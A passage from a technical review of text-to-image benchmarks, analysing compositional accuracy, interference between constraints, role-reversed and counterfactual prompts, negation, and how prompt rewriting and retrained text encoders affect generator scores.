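Mun and colleagues tested the open generator FLUX.2-Klein on 240 GenEval 2 prompts spread evenly over these lengths, with five seeds. It got 79.5% of atoms right, as measured by Soft-TIFA. With $p=0.795$, the formula gives the share of prompts with every atom right as 50% for three atoms, 10% for ten, and 26% on average across the lengths. A generator with no special difficulty in combining parts would therefore still fail about three prompts in four.

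The "prompt-level accuracy" of 35.7% that Mun and colleagues report for this generator is well above the predicted success rate, but the two aren't comparable because the reported figure is a geometric mean with partial credit. On a different benchmark, UniGenBench++, they report that the same generator passed 82.1% of individual checks and passed every check on 61.2% of prompts. If every prompt had three checks, which is the average, and errors were independent, it would pass 55% of prompts. The number of checks varies between prompts, which raises the prediction somewhat, but there is no sign that the generator does worse than independent errors would predict.

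The human judgments on GenEval 2 allow a better comparison because people marked both the atoms and the whole prompts. The next table applies the formula to the original prompts. Each pair gives the predicted success rate and then the observed one, in percent.

| Generator | Atoms right | 3–6 atoms | 7–10 atoms | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4 | 47.5 / 48.5 | 24.1 / 13.5 | 35.8 / 31.0 |
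| Qwen-Image | 82.0 | 42.0 / 44.5 | 19.0 / 9.0 | 30.5 / 26.8 |
| Bagel | 71.7 | 24.0 / 28.0 | 6.3 / 4.0 | 15.1 / 16.0 |
| Flux.1-dev | 67.0 | 18.2 / 29.5 | 3.7 / 1.0 | 10.9 / 15.3 |

Across all prompts, multiplying the success rates for the individual parts predicts each generator's full-prompt score to within five percentage points, and two of the four generators score higher than predicted. A score of 31% therefore does not necessarily mean that a generator has a specific problem with combining parts.

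The results are less reassuring when split by prompt length. All four generators match or beat the prediction on short prompts but fall below it on long ones. The shortfall is large for the two strongest. Gemini succeeded on about 27 of its 200 long prompts, while the formula predicts 48, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

The assumption of equal accuracy at every length is the most likely to be wrong. Longer prompts can include more relations and counts, which are harder than objects, but this doesn't seem to fully explain the low scores. For the ten-atom prompt "two stone motorcycles behind six green rabbits behind a black violin", multiplying Gemini's accuracy for each type of atom gives about 18%, but Gemini succeeded on 4% of prompts of that length. Either individual atoms become harder to get right in a crowded scene, or the errors are spread over more pictures than they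 would be if they were independent.

Errors can also cluster, which has the opposite effect of raising the share of pictures with no errors. If a generator leaves out the rabbits, it usually gets their number and colour wrong too, so three atoms fail but only one picture is spoiled. Flux.1-dev misses more than a tenth of its objects, so clustering may partly explain why it scores above the prediction on short prompts. Gemini misses about one object in a hundred, so clustering can do little to raise its score.

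### Do constraints interfere with each other?

A survey at the AAAI conference makes a much stronger claim. Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026), in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, argue that generators which can handle negation, counting and spatial relations separately collapse when a prompt combines them. They measure interference with the ratio

$$\rho=\frac{F}{F_{\text{count}}\,F_{\text{spatial}}\,F_{\text{negation}}}$$

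where $F$ is the probability of meeting all the constraints and the other terms are the success rates for each. A ratio of 1 means that multiplication predicts the result, and a ratio below 1 means that the combination does worse. Their worked example has three success rates of 70%, which multiply to 34.3%, and a joint rate of about 20%, so that $\rho\approx0.58$.

Those numbers are illustrative, not measured. Vatsa and colleagues cite a 2023 benchmark for the claim that performance is consistently worse than multiplication predicts. They also suggest a mechanism, "constraint trading", in which a generator that gets the layout right gets the number of objects wrong, or one that leaves out flowers as asked also drops something the user wanted. This is plausible and would produce this kind of shortfall, since each picture would tend to have some error.

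The corresponding ratio in the GenEval 2 data is 0.87 for Gemini over all prompts and 1.40 for Flux.1-dev. On Gemini's long prompts it is 0.56, well under the 0.75 that Vatsa and colleagues offer as a possible threshold for pronounced interference. The data therefore contradict the claim that performance generally collapses whenever constraints are combined, but interference could still occur in crowded scenes. They don't test negation, because no GenEval 2 prompt includes an instruction to leave something out. GPT-Image-2's progress is also evidence against the survey's view that current designs can't close the gap, unless the built-in reasoning that Bai and colleagues think it has counts as a new design.

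The "success rate for counting" could mean how often the generator draws three apples when the prompt asks for nothing else, or how often it does so when the apples must also stand to the left of a vase. If the rate drops from 90% to 70% when the vase is added, the constraints interfere. Multiplying the rates from the combined prompts would hide this interference, because the 70% already includes the drop.

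Averaging over prompts of different difficulty can also hide interference. Suppose that every atom is right in half the prompts, and that each atom is right 60% of the time in the other half. The average atom accuracy is 80%, so the formula predicts that 51% of three-atom prompts will succeed. If errors are independent within each prompt, 61% will succeed. Interference could then lower the success rate by ten points, and the result would still match the formula.

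Researchers could have one generator draw each constraint alone, then every pair, then all of them together, with the same objects throughout and many seeds per prompt. People would need to mark whether each image meets each constraint in its prompt. Comparing a constraint's success rate alone with its rate alongside others would show whether the added constraints make it harder to meet. Comparing the share of images that meet every constraint in a prompt with the product of the individual success rates for that prompt would show whether errors cluster in the same images or spread across them.

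In *Imag-Eval*, the closest design so far, Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque (2026) varied the number of objects and the number of constraints separately over 1,140 prompts and had 14 people annotate the results. They also tried not to penalise a missing object twice. They conclude that difficulty depends mainly on how many constraints a generator must tie to particular objects, rather than on prompt length. This fits the idea that crowding makes each part harder. The design doesn't isolate interference, though, because the hard prompts ask for up to five instances and the easy ones for at most two, and drawing five of something is harder even when nothing else is requested.

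### What the scores say about the five causes

Benchmark studies have clearly separated scoring error, but none of the other four causes, from the rest by having people recheck the images. In GenEval, scoring error accounted for most of the best generator's apparent failures.

Breaking the scores down by atom narrows the remaining explanations. If a generator includes 99% of the requested objects, it has not lost the nouns, so a misreading would have to concern their number or arrangement. When it makes the wrong object green, a natural explanation is that it represented the colour and the object without binding them together, but the text encoder could have attached the colour correctly and the image component could have let it spread. A training prior seems less likely to determine whether a green bagel goes to the left or right of a metal flamingo, since there is hardly a usual arrangement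 of the two, though it could still affect the flamingo's colour. Wrong counts might come from a vague representation of "seven" or from difficulty fitting seven animals into the frame.

GPT-Image-2's better overall score could mean that it represents requests more accurately, renders them more reliably, or both. The scores also don't measure whether a model responds correctly when the roles in a request are swapped, because GenEval 2 draws its combinations at random and does not pair each request with its reverse. A model that only matches keywords could still produce a correct picture of a rabbit chasing a sheep.

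## Reversed and counterfactual image requests

A keyword matcher that draws a cat chasing a mouse whenever a prompt mentions both animals will always get "a cat chasing a mouse" right and "a mouse chasing a cat" wrong. On a benchmark with equal numbers of both requests, it scores 50%, which could be mistaken for partial understanding. Scoring the two requests as a pair avoids this mistake because the matcher never gets both right, and its sensitivity $\Delta$ is zero.

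Researchers learn more from testing a hard request together with its reverse than from testing the hard request alone. A generator that fails on "a mouse chasing a cat" might be bad at drawing mice or chases. If it succeeds on "a cat chasing a mouse", which has the same animals and the same action, neither explanation works. The remaining possible causes are the reversed roles and whatever comes with them, such as the unusual pose of a cat fleeing from a mouse.

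Some generators respond to any change of wording, so a difference between two pictures may have nothing to do with meaning. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, therefore compared each sentence with two reorderings, one that changed the meaning and one that kept it, for instance by using the passive. Let $I_a$ be the picture drawn from the original sentence $T_a$, $I_v$ the picture drawn from a reordering $T_v$, and $S(T,I)$ a multimodal model's rating of how well a picture fits a sentence. The change between the pictures is

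$$\gamma=|S(T_a,I_v)-S(T_a,I_a)|+|S(T_v,I_v)-S(T_v,I_a)|$$

The final score is $\gamma$ for the reordering that changes the meaning minus $\gamma$ for the one that keeps it, and the ideal is 1. The best of 13 generators scored about 0.2. Scores averaged 0.07 for relations between objects and 0.17 to 0.19 for attributes, even though the same pictures got fairly good ratings of 0.6 to 0.8 for fitting their prompts. Because the formula uses absolute values, a generator that swapped the roles in every request would get a perfect score, even though its $\Delta$ would be negative.

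Generators can also swap roles without defaulting to a familiar scene. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) documents image edits in which the order of mention leads a generator to give actions to the wrong figures. One of its prompts asks for a camel looking up and a horse looking down. Neither animal is usually the one pictured looking up, so a training prior about camels and horses is unlikely to explain a swap.

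### How often the training captions contain the scene

The popular explanation for why image models struggle to draw a horse riding an astronaut is that their training data contain many astronauts on horses and hardly any horses on astronauts. Lovering and Pavlick (2023), in *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*, tested this explanation on Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose training data are public. They ran a grammar parser over about 1.37 billion captions and counted triples of subject, verb and object, such as dog–chase–ball. They then chose 769 drawable triples, generated one picture for each, and had five people rate how well the picture matched its prompt on a scale from 0 to 1.

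A linear regression estimated how the ratings depended on the frequency of the requested triple, the frequency of its reverse, and how often each word appeared in each role elsewhere. The table gives the change in rating for a tenfold increase in frequency.

| Triples requested | Average rating | Effect of the triple's own frequency | Effect of the reverse's frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse absent from the captions | 0.56 | +0.31 | – |
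| Requested triple absent from the captions | 0.44 | – | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Both present, requested order more common | 0.50 | +0.25 | −0.40 |
| Both present, reverse more common | 0.46 | +0.14 | −0.11 (not significant) |

Seeing the requested scene in training clearly helps. When the requested triple appeared more than 100 times and its reverse was absent, 18 of 26 pictures counted as successes. The evidence that a common reverse does harm is much more mixed. Lovering and Pavlick illustrate this effect in their abstract with the horse and the astronaut, but the effect is strong only in the third row, where the user asks for the usual order. A horse riding an astronaut belongs in the second or fourth row, where they could not distinguish the effect from zero. They acknowledge that they found no strong evidence for the popular explanation.

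For triples absent from the captions, the roles that words usually play predicted ratings better. The more often the requested subject appeared as an object elsewhere, the lower the rating (−0.19 for each tenfold increase). A request for "a ball chasing a dog" may fail because balls seldom chase anything, regardless of how often dogs chase balls.

A common reverse may still be harmful, even though no effect was found. The 835 ratings in the second row cover only about 167 pictures, one per prompt, and most of those pictures were already poor, so their ratings had little room to drop. The counts are also noisy. Of 100 sampled captions in which the parser had found a triple, 36 should not have yielded one, and errors like these tend to make real effects look smaller.

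The failures were also of different kinds. In a sample of failed pictures of rare triples, five out of six showed only the subject or only the object, so they were omissions rather than role reversals.

The web version of Lovering and Pavlick's study now opens with a note in which Lovering writes that reinforcement learning methods have "apparently helped" since 2023. Lovering still expects the underlying problem to persist in a milder form and knows of no systematic fix.

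### Teaching the two roles separately

Malakouti and Kovashka (2025), in *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argue much more firmly that these failures occur because the reversed scene is common. They noticed that generators that fail on "mouse chasing cat" can succeed on "mouse chasing boy". Both scenes are rare and both need a mouse that chases, so the mouse's usual role can't explain the difference. They attribute it to the training data, in which cats often chase mice and boys seldom do.

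The comparison is clever, but it relies on frequencies that were inferred rather than counted, and a boy differs from a cat in other ways. It also shows that a generator can draw a mouse chasing something, which makes a simple inability to render one a less likely explanation.

To test the idea, the researchers built a training method called ReBind. For each rare scene, a language model generates intermediate scenes that keep one participant in its unusual role and replace the other. For a mouse chasing a cat, these might be a mouse chasing a boy and a girl chasing a cat. DALL-E 3 generates pictures of the scenes from detailed prompts, and a filter keeps those that match the intended caption better than the reversed one. The researchers then fine-tune SDXL, an open image generator, on these pictures with short captions. The fine-tuning data includes no pictures of a mouse chasing a cat.

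Malakouti and Kovashka tested ReBind on ten actions, including riding, feeding and carrying, each in its common and its reversed form. They report that people preferred ReBind's pictures to those of leading methods more than 78% of the time. Fine-tuning directly on pictures of both the common and the rare scene worked less well because the model overfitted to the common one.

If SDXL can combine a mouse learned as chaser with a cat learned as quarry, it passes a modest test of recombination. That is evidence against the idea that it stores each scene as one rigid pattern, at least after fine-tuning. It is less evidence about why the original model failed, because fine-tuning may have weakened the bias toward the usual scene, strengthened the link between word order and role, or only taught the model what the unusual poses look like. A preference for the rare scenes is also not enough by itself.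 The model must still handle the common request correctly, since a model that now drew every mouse as the chaser would have swapped one default for another.

### Changing the laws of nature

Reversing two roles changes one relation. Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, changed the rules of the whole scene. Their benchmark, CF-World, has 1,092 scenarios from physics, biology, chemistry, geography and sociology, each with three prompts:

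- Level 1 describes an ordinary scene, such as a person wading in a swimming pool.
- Level 2 changes a law and states the visible result. The water has infinitely strong surface tension, so the person walks on top of it.
- Level 3 changes the law and leaves the generator to work out the result.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote 3,000 candidate scenarios, and five of the researchers reviewed them and kept about a third. Gemini also wrote the scoring questions. Most of the weight goes to whether the main subject obeys the rule, about a third to whether the rest of the scene does, and a little to picture quality. Two vision-language models, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL, then judged the pictures separately. These are some of the scores under the Gemini judge:

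| Generator | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| BAGEL-CoT | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| BAGEL | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

All 14 generators scored lower at each successive level, and the closed models' scores fell much less than the open models'. The scores are not success rates, because a sharp picture that doesn't reflect the altered law at all can still get up to 3 points out of 22, or about 0.14, for its quality.

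One scoring rule exaggerates the drop from level 1 to level 2. If a generator scores below 0.5 on the ordinary scene, it automatically gets zero for both altered versions. If every picture were simply right or wrong, this rule would give Qwen-Image a level 2 score of zero in a fifth of the scenarios, and its success rate in the rest would be about 0.48. That is still far below its level 1 score of 0.80, so the rule explains only a small part of the drop.

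The change in the judges' instructions after level 1 is a bigger worry. At level 1, Gemini was told to give full marks to a picture that conveyed the core idea. At levels 2 and 3, it was warned that models often default to normal objects and told to check carefully. The Qwen judge was told to be "balanced" at level 1 and "strict, adversarial" at levels 2 and 3. The drop from level 1 to level 2 therefore combines the effects of harder requests and stricter marking. Comparisons between levels 2 and 3 don't have this problem, because both levels use the same instructions.

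### Is it a prior or a rule that the model didn't apply?

Lei and colleagues attribute the drop to "prior lock-in". By this they mean that knowledge of the world becomes so entangled with knowledge of how things look that a stronger prior makes counterfactual scenes harder to draw. They cite Qwen-Image, which does well on ordinary scenes but not correspondingly well on altered ones.

Among the open models, however, those that are better at ordinary scenes are generally better at altered ones. Across all ten, the rank correlation between level 1 and level 2 scores is about 0.98 under the Gemini judge and 0.70 under the Qwen judge. Under the Qwen judge, Qwen-Image scores higher than FLUX.2-dev at level 1 and lower at level 2, but under the Gemini judge FLUX.2-dev scores higher at both. These scores give little reason to think that a strong prior does harm, though it could do some that greater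 general ability outweighs.

Lei and colleagues also ran three diagnostic experiments on the open models:

- *Rules without scenery.* They wrote 198 prompts about simple symbolic elements under 33 rules, some ordinary and some altered, such as gravity that pulls to the left.
- *Unusual pairs.* They compared 113 pairs of concepts that rarely occur together with common pairs, with no altered rule to apply.
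- *Descriptions in place of nouns.* They took the level 2 prompts and replaced the names of the key objects or attributes with descriptions, in case the names were triggering the usual picture.

Averaged over the ten models, the results were as follows.

| Experiment | Baseline | Changed version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rules, then altered rules | 0.38 | 0.33 | −0.05 |
| Common pairs, then rare pairs | 0.97 | 0.85 | −0.12 |
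| Nouns, then descriptions | 0.35 | 0.38 | +0.04 |

The rule experiment is the strongest evidence against the lock-in account. The models scored only 0.38 when the rules were ordinary, and only 0.05 lower when the rules were altered. Qwen-Image scored 0.40 in both conditions. A prior in favour of ordinary gravity can't explain why a model fails to depict ordinary gravity. The models seem to fail mostly because they can't turn a stated rule, even an ordinary one, into an arrangement of shapes.

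Rare pairs are better evidence that the prior contributes to failures. The models draw common pairs almost perfectly, so they aren't generally incompetent, but their scores fall by 0.12 when the pair is unusual. Some of that drop may still come from execution, since rare combinations can be awkward to draw.

Replacing nouns helped every model, but only by 0.01 to 0.09. The average gain is about 8% of the gap between levels 1 and 2 under the same judge. For several models the gain is no larger than the variation between random seeds, though FLUX.2-dev's gain of 0.09 clearly exceeds it. Lei and colleagues accept that word-triggered priors are not the main source of the level 2 failures. They also suggest that diffusion models have shallow, word-based priors, while unified models, which combine language and images in one network, have deeper ones. That seems premature, because SANA 1.5 and Qwen-Image,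 both diffusion models, gained 0.02, while the unified model Show-o2 gained 0.06.

They conclude that reasoning about rules is the main bottleneck. This fits level 3 but does not easily explain level 2, where the prompt already states the outcome, such as the swimmer walking on the water, so the model does not have to deduce it. Yet Qwen-Image's score falls by 0.42 between levels 1 and 2 and by only 0.15 between levels 2 and 3. Harsher marking, longer prompts, unusual poses and a tendency to draw the familiar scene could all contribute to the larger drop.

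Results for BAGEL-CoT, a version of BAGEL that reasons in text before drawing, support the same conclusion. Reasoning raised the level 3 score by 0.11, as expected if it helps with deduction, but it raised the level 2 score by 0.13. It also helped about as much with ordinary symbolic rules as with altered ones. So the benefit isn't specific to counterfactuals. Perhaps the reasoning turns a complicated prompt into a plainer description that the image component can follow.

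Average scores can't show why a generator fails on a particular scenario, but comparing its pictures across levels could. If it draws the swimmer on the water at level 2 and in the water at level 3, it can render the scene despite the prior, so it probably failed at the deduction. If it draws the swimmer in the water at both levels, the prior is a more likely cause, as it is for robots that keep reaching for a familiar target. A picture that is wrong in another way, such as a swimmer hovering above the pool, suggests a problem with the rule or the rendering. Researchers would need several seeds per prompt and a record of how each picture failed.

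Generators can also misapply a rule when no familiar scene competes with it. *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (2026) compares directions given from the viewer's position with directions given from an object's own position. If a man faces the viewer, his left is the viewer's right. Where the two frames reverse left and right like this, accuracy was 68.5% for viewer-based directions and 18.8% for object-based ones. A generator that drew the right figures but chose sides at random would score higher than 18.8%. The low score suggests that generators systematically misread "his left" as the viewer's left, an error unrelated to where the figures usually stand.

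### Requests to leave something out

Negation is another small change in wording that should change the picture a lot. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, paired prompts that include something with prompts that exclude it, such as a rural road with an ambulance and the same road without one. People judged pictures from two open generators, FLUX.2-klein and Qwen-Image-2512. The unwanted thing was visible in 87.3% of the pictures that should have excluded it. In 3 of 600 pairs, it appeared only when the prompt excluded it.

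On an automatic score that runs from −1 to 1, GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image reached about 0.09, roughly three times the open models' score on the same prompts. The size of that score is not very reliable, because people counted 6.2% of the pairs they checked as full successes while the software counted 0.5%, and the two agreed only slightly better than chance on how to classify each pair.

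*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tests image generators on requests for objects that lack a property or relation, such as "a non-red cup". A generator fails if it leaves the cup out. Across eleven model configurations, accuracy on colours fell from 85.0% for positive requests to 31.3% for negated ones, while accuracy on nearness hardly changed, from 45.8% to 43.2%.

It would be easy to conclude that generators handle "not near" well and "non-red" badly, but the opposite is closer to the truth. Suppose that a generator ignores the negation and draws the same pictures for both requests. Each picture with the right objects then passes exactly one of the two, so

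$$P(\text{pass}\mid\text{negated})\le 1-P(\text{pass}\mid\text{positive})$$

For colours, this limit is 15.0%. The observed 31.3% is higher, so the "non-" does affect some pictures. For nearness the limit is 54.2%, and a generator that ignored "not" could easily score 43.2%. The same calculation separates the models, using their accuracy on prompts with a single statement:

| Generator | Positive | Negated | Limit if it ignores the negation |
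|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 76.3 | 42.6 | 23.7 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 72.8 | 29.0 | 27.2 |
| Qwen-Image | 67.5 | 35.2 | 32.5 |
| BLIP3-o NEXT | 67.2 | 48.7 | 32.8 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 63.7 | 31.4 | 36.3 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 55.2 | 54.8 | 44.8 |

FLUX.2-klein, Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo score about what they would if they ignored the negation. The other three clearly exceed that score, so they respond to the negation at least some of the time. FLUX.2-dev scores 34 points lower when the prompt includes negation, but it still shows the largest response to negation in the table.

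A training prior about the world is a poor explanation for the colour failures, because most cups aren't red. A generator would probably pass most of the time if the prompt never mentioned red, so mentioning the colour seems to put it in the picture. Gautam and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On their automatic score, open models did best when the prompt used an opposite, such as "dirty" in place of "clean", which avoids naming the unwanted property. Models may also add objects such as streetlights because the scene usually contains them. A third prompt that doesn't mention the object or property would separate the effect of naming it from the effect of the usual scene, and Elfatairy and colleagues propose this control for future work.

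Attempts to repair the text encoder have had mixed results. Elfatairy and colleagues found that an encoder trained to handle negation raised the overall accuracy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 only from 14.5% to 14.9%, although the two runs also used different guidance settings. *SpaceVLM* (2025) reports a gain of up to 37% on 107 negated prompts with GALIP, an older type of generator that takes the whole prompt as a single vector. The method removes the unwanted concept from that vector, so GALIP does not have to handle the negation. The gain suggests that GALIP can draw the scene without the unwanted object once the concept is removed from the vector.

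## Rephrasing tests: the same generator given the request in another form

Removing the unwanted concept from GALIP's prompt vector gives the generator the same request in another form, but rewording the request is simpler. If a generator fails on one wording and succeeds on another that means the same thing, it can render the scene, so the failure must have arisen between the words and the image component. This could be because the text encoder encoded the request incorrectly, did not bind its parts together, or produced vectors that could not outweigh a training prior.

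This reasoning works only if both wordings ask for the same picture and the generator gets the same number of attempts with each. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026) describes a suitable design, which uses 24 rewrites of each GenEval prompt that keep the objects, counts, colours and positions the same. Every version starts from the same noise, so any difference between the pictures is mainly due to the wording.

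In the best-known rewording test, a looser one from 2022, bneyshabur reported that Imagen did better with "A horse riding on back of an astronaut" than with the original prompt, and that "on shoulders of" produced the right scene almost every time. The suggested reason was that "on back of" usually describes riding a horse, while "shoulders" gives the model more hints.

But shoulder rides are also a familiar scene, usually with a child on an adult. Someone replying to the thread noticed that the picture had human legs over the astronaut's shoulder. Imagen may have replaced one stock picture with another and put a horse's body in it, without using the word order. To check, one could ask for "an astronaut riding on shoulders of a horse". If the horse still ended up on top, the word "shoulders" would explain its position.

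### Separating rewording from retrying

Newer generators show much larger effects. Bai and colleagues tested Qwen-Image-2.1, an open generator, on GenEval 2. Its score (a geometric mean, not a success rate) was 15.0 with the original prompts, 55.2 when its official prompt enhancer rewrote them, and 79.5 inside GenDAG, an agent that plans, checks and redraws.

The first jump, from 15.0 to 55.2, comes from rewording, because the generator drew one picture per prompt from a fixed seed. The second jump is harder to interpret. GenDAG writes a plan for each request, and 74% of its GenEval 2 plans include a loop that checks the picture against a list of requirements and revises the prompt up to twice. After that, a final check can trigger up to three more pictures. Across all five benchmarks in the study, one of these later pictures replaced the original in 67% of runs.

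Scores from other agents using the same generator suggest that checking the pictures accounts for much of the second jump. Mind-Brush, which retrieves information and reasons but never inspects its pictures, scored 50.9, slightly below plain prompt enhancement. GEMS, which checks and refines each picture, scored 77.1. The two agents also differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

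Mun and colleagues measured retrying more directly with FLUX.2-Klein. A single picture scored 34.2 on GenEval 2, and choosing the best of 32 scored 41.6. Their system, EPIC, scored 71.5 with an average of only 13.6 calls to the generator or editor, so most of its advantage came from finding and fixing errors. Refinement without visual feedback seems to achieve much less. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) reports that letting a language model critique its own rewrite improved results only marginally, while showing it a draft image helped substantially.

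A success after several edits is weaker evidence about the generator than a success after rewording, because the editor may never receive the whole arrangement in one instruction. If it is told to add two cups and then recolour a bowl, the finished picture shows that the system could build the scene in steps, but not that the generator could have drawn it from a single description.

Rewording also helps some generators much more than others. In *Rewriting Without a Rewriter*, Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade (2026) gave several generators the same rewrites and drew one picture per prompt from the same seed. On GenEval 2, rewriting raised the share of requirements met from 57.9% to 81.6% for Qwen-Image-2.1, but only from 80.0% to 82.2% for FLUX.2-klein.

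Qwen-Image-2.1 may just need long, explicit prompts. Bai and colleagues found that an earlier version, Qwen-Image-2512, scored 35.1 with the original prompts, more than twice its successor's score. If the newer model was trained mainly on detailed captions, it could fail on a terse prompt even when the arrangement is simple. One could test this by padding the prompts with irrelevant detail in the enhancer's style. If that helped as much as restating who stands where, the failures would be weak evidence about composition.

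### GenOlympiad

Hu and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the 801 prompts of GenOlympiad, and kept the image generator, GPT-Image-2.5, and the scoring the same. The strict score, which counts only pictures that meet every requirement, rose from 14.9 to 33.0.

They also had GPT-5.6 Sol draw the pictures itself by writing web page code. The table compares the strict scores and includes a second run of GPT-Image-2.5 on the original prompts, which gives some idea of how much scores vary by chance.

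| Type of prompt | GPT-Image-2.5 | Same, second run | With GPT-5.6 Sol's rewrites | GPT-5.6 Sol drawing in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden computation | 6.5 | 10.4 | 55.8 | 53.3 |
| Text | 30.4 | 25.6 | 62.2 | 62.5 |
| Counterfactual | 23.0 | 18.4 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| Quantity and precision | 13.2 | 12.7 | 24.3 | 31.6 |
| Symbols and notation | 20.5 | 13.5 | 30.4 | 42.3 |
| Spatial and 3D | 18.4 | 16.5 | 12.5 | 28.2 |
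| All nine types | 14.9 | 14.2 | 33.0 | 37.5 |

The largest gain is on prompts that require an unstated computation, such as the one for 23 dice with a given total. A rewriter can choose the 23 numbers, so that the generator only has to draw them. This solves part of the task, which is different from wording the user's request more clearly.

With the rewrites, scores on counterfactual prompts, such as one for a football team celebrating because it came last, were 10 points higher than in the first run and almost 15 points higher than in the second. The rewrites therefore seem to help, although the size of the gain is uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same on these prompts when it drew the scene in code, without an image generator. If GPT-Image-2.5's training prior often overrode an explicit description, one might expect drawing in code to score higher. But people and objects are hard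 to draw in code, which could hide such an effect. The two methods may also succeed on different prompts.

The score on spatial prompts fell from 18.4 to 12.5. With an average of 89 prompts per type, that is only about five pictures. The decline is a little more credible because a second rewriter, PromptEnhancer-32B, also lowered the score, to 8.9. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28.2 on spatial prompts when it could specify positions in code, so it evidently works out more layouts than the image generator draws correctly from its descriptions. Either prose is a poor way to specify three-point perspective, or GPT-Image-2.5 can't render it reliably.

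PromptEnhancer-32B made almost no difference overall, with a strict score of 15.1. It may be unable to solve the problems, since its rewrites reached only 15.2 on hidden computation, compared with 55.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol's. It may also not suit the generator. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) warns that a rewriter tuned to the captions one model learned from can make another model's pictures worse. A rewrite that doesn't improve the result is therefore weak evidence that the generator can't draw the scene.

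GPT-6 Astra, drawing in code, had the highest score in the study, 40.5. Its pictures were less attractive than those of the best image generators, but a single language model both represents the request and constructs the picture, so the errors can't come from a handoff to a separate image generator.

### Does the rewriter do the combining?

A rewriter may do the difficult part, in which case the success belongs to the whole system and shows little about how well the generator understood the original request. The strongest evidence for this objection comes from *Pixel is All You Need* (2026), in which Chu, Shi and colleagues printed a question and an empty answer box on a card and told image and video models to complete the task. The questions ranged from copying a string to arithmetic and general knowledge.

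Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro got none of the answers right with its built-in rewriter off and 91.7% right with it on. The cards, instruction and seeds were the same in both conditions. For open models, Chu and colleagues could also edit the rewritten prompts. Qwen-Image-2.1 scored 86.0% with a rewriter. When the researchers deleted only the answers from the rewrites, it got none of the factual or arithmetic questions right, so the answers had evidently come from the rewriter.

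The zero scores without a rewriter exaggerate the problem, because the models also couldn't copy a visible string. They may not have treated the words on the card as instructions. Further training taught four open models to copy new strings correctly 80% to 93% of the time, but it didn't fix their reasoning, and none got more than 2% of the arithmetic questions right.

In Qwen-Image-2.1, the answer was often available in the text encoder. Chu and colleagues applied the encoder's own word-prediction layer to the vectors it passes to the image component. For 140 of 150 factual questions, the start of the right answer was among the ten most likely tokens, yet the generator wrote none of the answers. Here the model closely resembles the invented generator with an unread note.

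Neither a request for a horse riding an astronaut nor a GenEval 2 prompt contains a hidden answer that a rewriter could reveal, but a rewriter can still do some of the combining. Given "two stone motorcycles behind six green rabbits behind a black violin", it can work out which objects are in front and describe each object in a separate sentence. Abdulrahman and colleagues told their rewriter to preserve every requirement and invent nothing, but allowed it to reorganise the request and resolve references.

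*PromptSMC* (2026) includes separate instructions for a language model to rephrase the prompt without changing its meaning or adding details, and to write a more detailed description. Comparing the results could distinguish these kinds of help. If rephrasing alone worked as well as adding detail, the added detail couldn't explain the improvement. In CF-World, replacing nouns with descriptions while keeping the altered scene the same produced only a small gain.

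### Moving the rewriter's work into the text encoder

Abdulrahman and colleagues came closer to answering the objection by removing the rewriter after training. They froze the image component and trained only the text encoder, so that a plain prompt $p$ would guide the image in the way that its rewrite $p'$ does. The main part of the training objective is

$$\mathcal L=\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}w_k\left\lVert v(z_k,\sigma_k,E_\theta(p))-v(z_k,\sigma_k,E_{\bar\theta}(p'))\right\rVert^2$$

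Here $z_k$ is the unfinished image at step $k$, $\sigma_k$ is its noise level, and $v$ is the direction in which the frozen component would change it. $E_\theta$ is the encoder being trained, $E_{\bar\theta}$ is a slowly updated copy of it, and $w_k$ weights the steps. The method, SUBTEXT, also reserves extra positions after the prompt and trains them to resemble the vectors of words the rewrite adds, such as "bare" and "branches" for "a cherry tree in winter".

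The table gives the percentage of requirements met on GenEval 2, whose prompts state everything, and on five sets of reasoning prompts that leave something to infer.

| Generator | GenEval 2, plain | Rewritten | New encoder, plain | Reasoning, plain | Rewritten | New encoder, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-Medium | 63.6 | 69.5 | 68.7 | 37.7 | 50.8 | 43.0 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 80.0 | 82.2 | 82.5 | 47.4 | 61.8 | 52.8 |
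| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 57.9 | 81.6 | 82.6 | 42.0 | 61.6 | 53.4 |

On GenEval 2, the new encoder does about as well as the rewriter. For Qwen-Image-2.1, this is good evidence that the image component could already draw much of what the plain prompts described but was getting poor guidance. On the reasoning prompts, the new encoder recovers only 38% to 58% of the rewriter's gain, depending on the generator. The rewriter is therefore still needed for much of the inference.

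These results don't show whether the problem with the old guidance was misreading, unbound parts or a strong prior, because training could have fixed any of these. The encoder also learned from rewrites, so the results show what a text encoder can learn to do, which may differ from what it did before.

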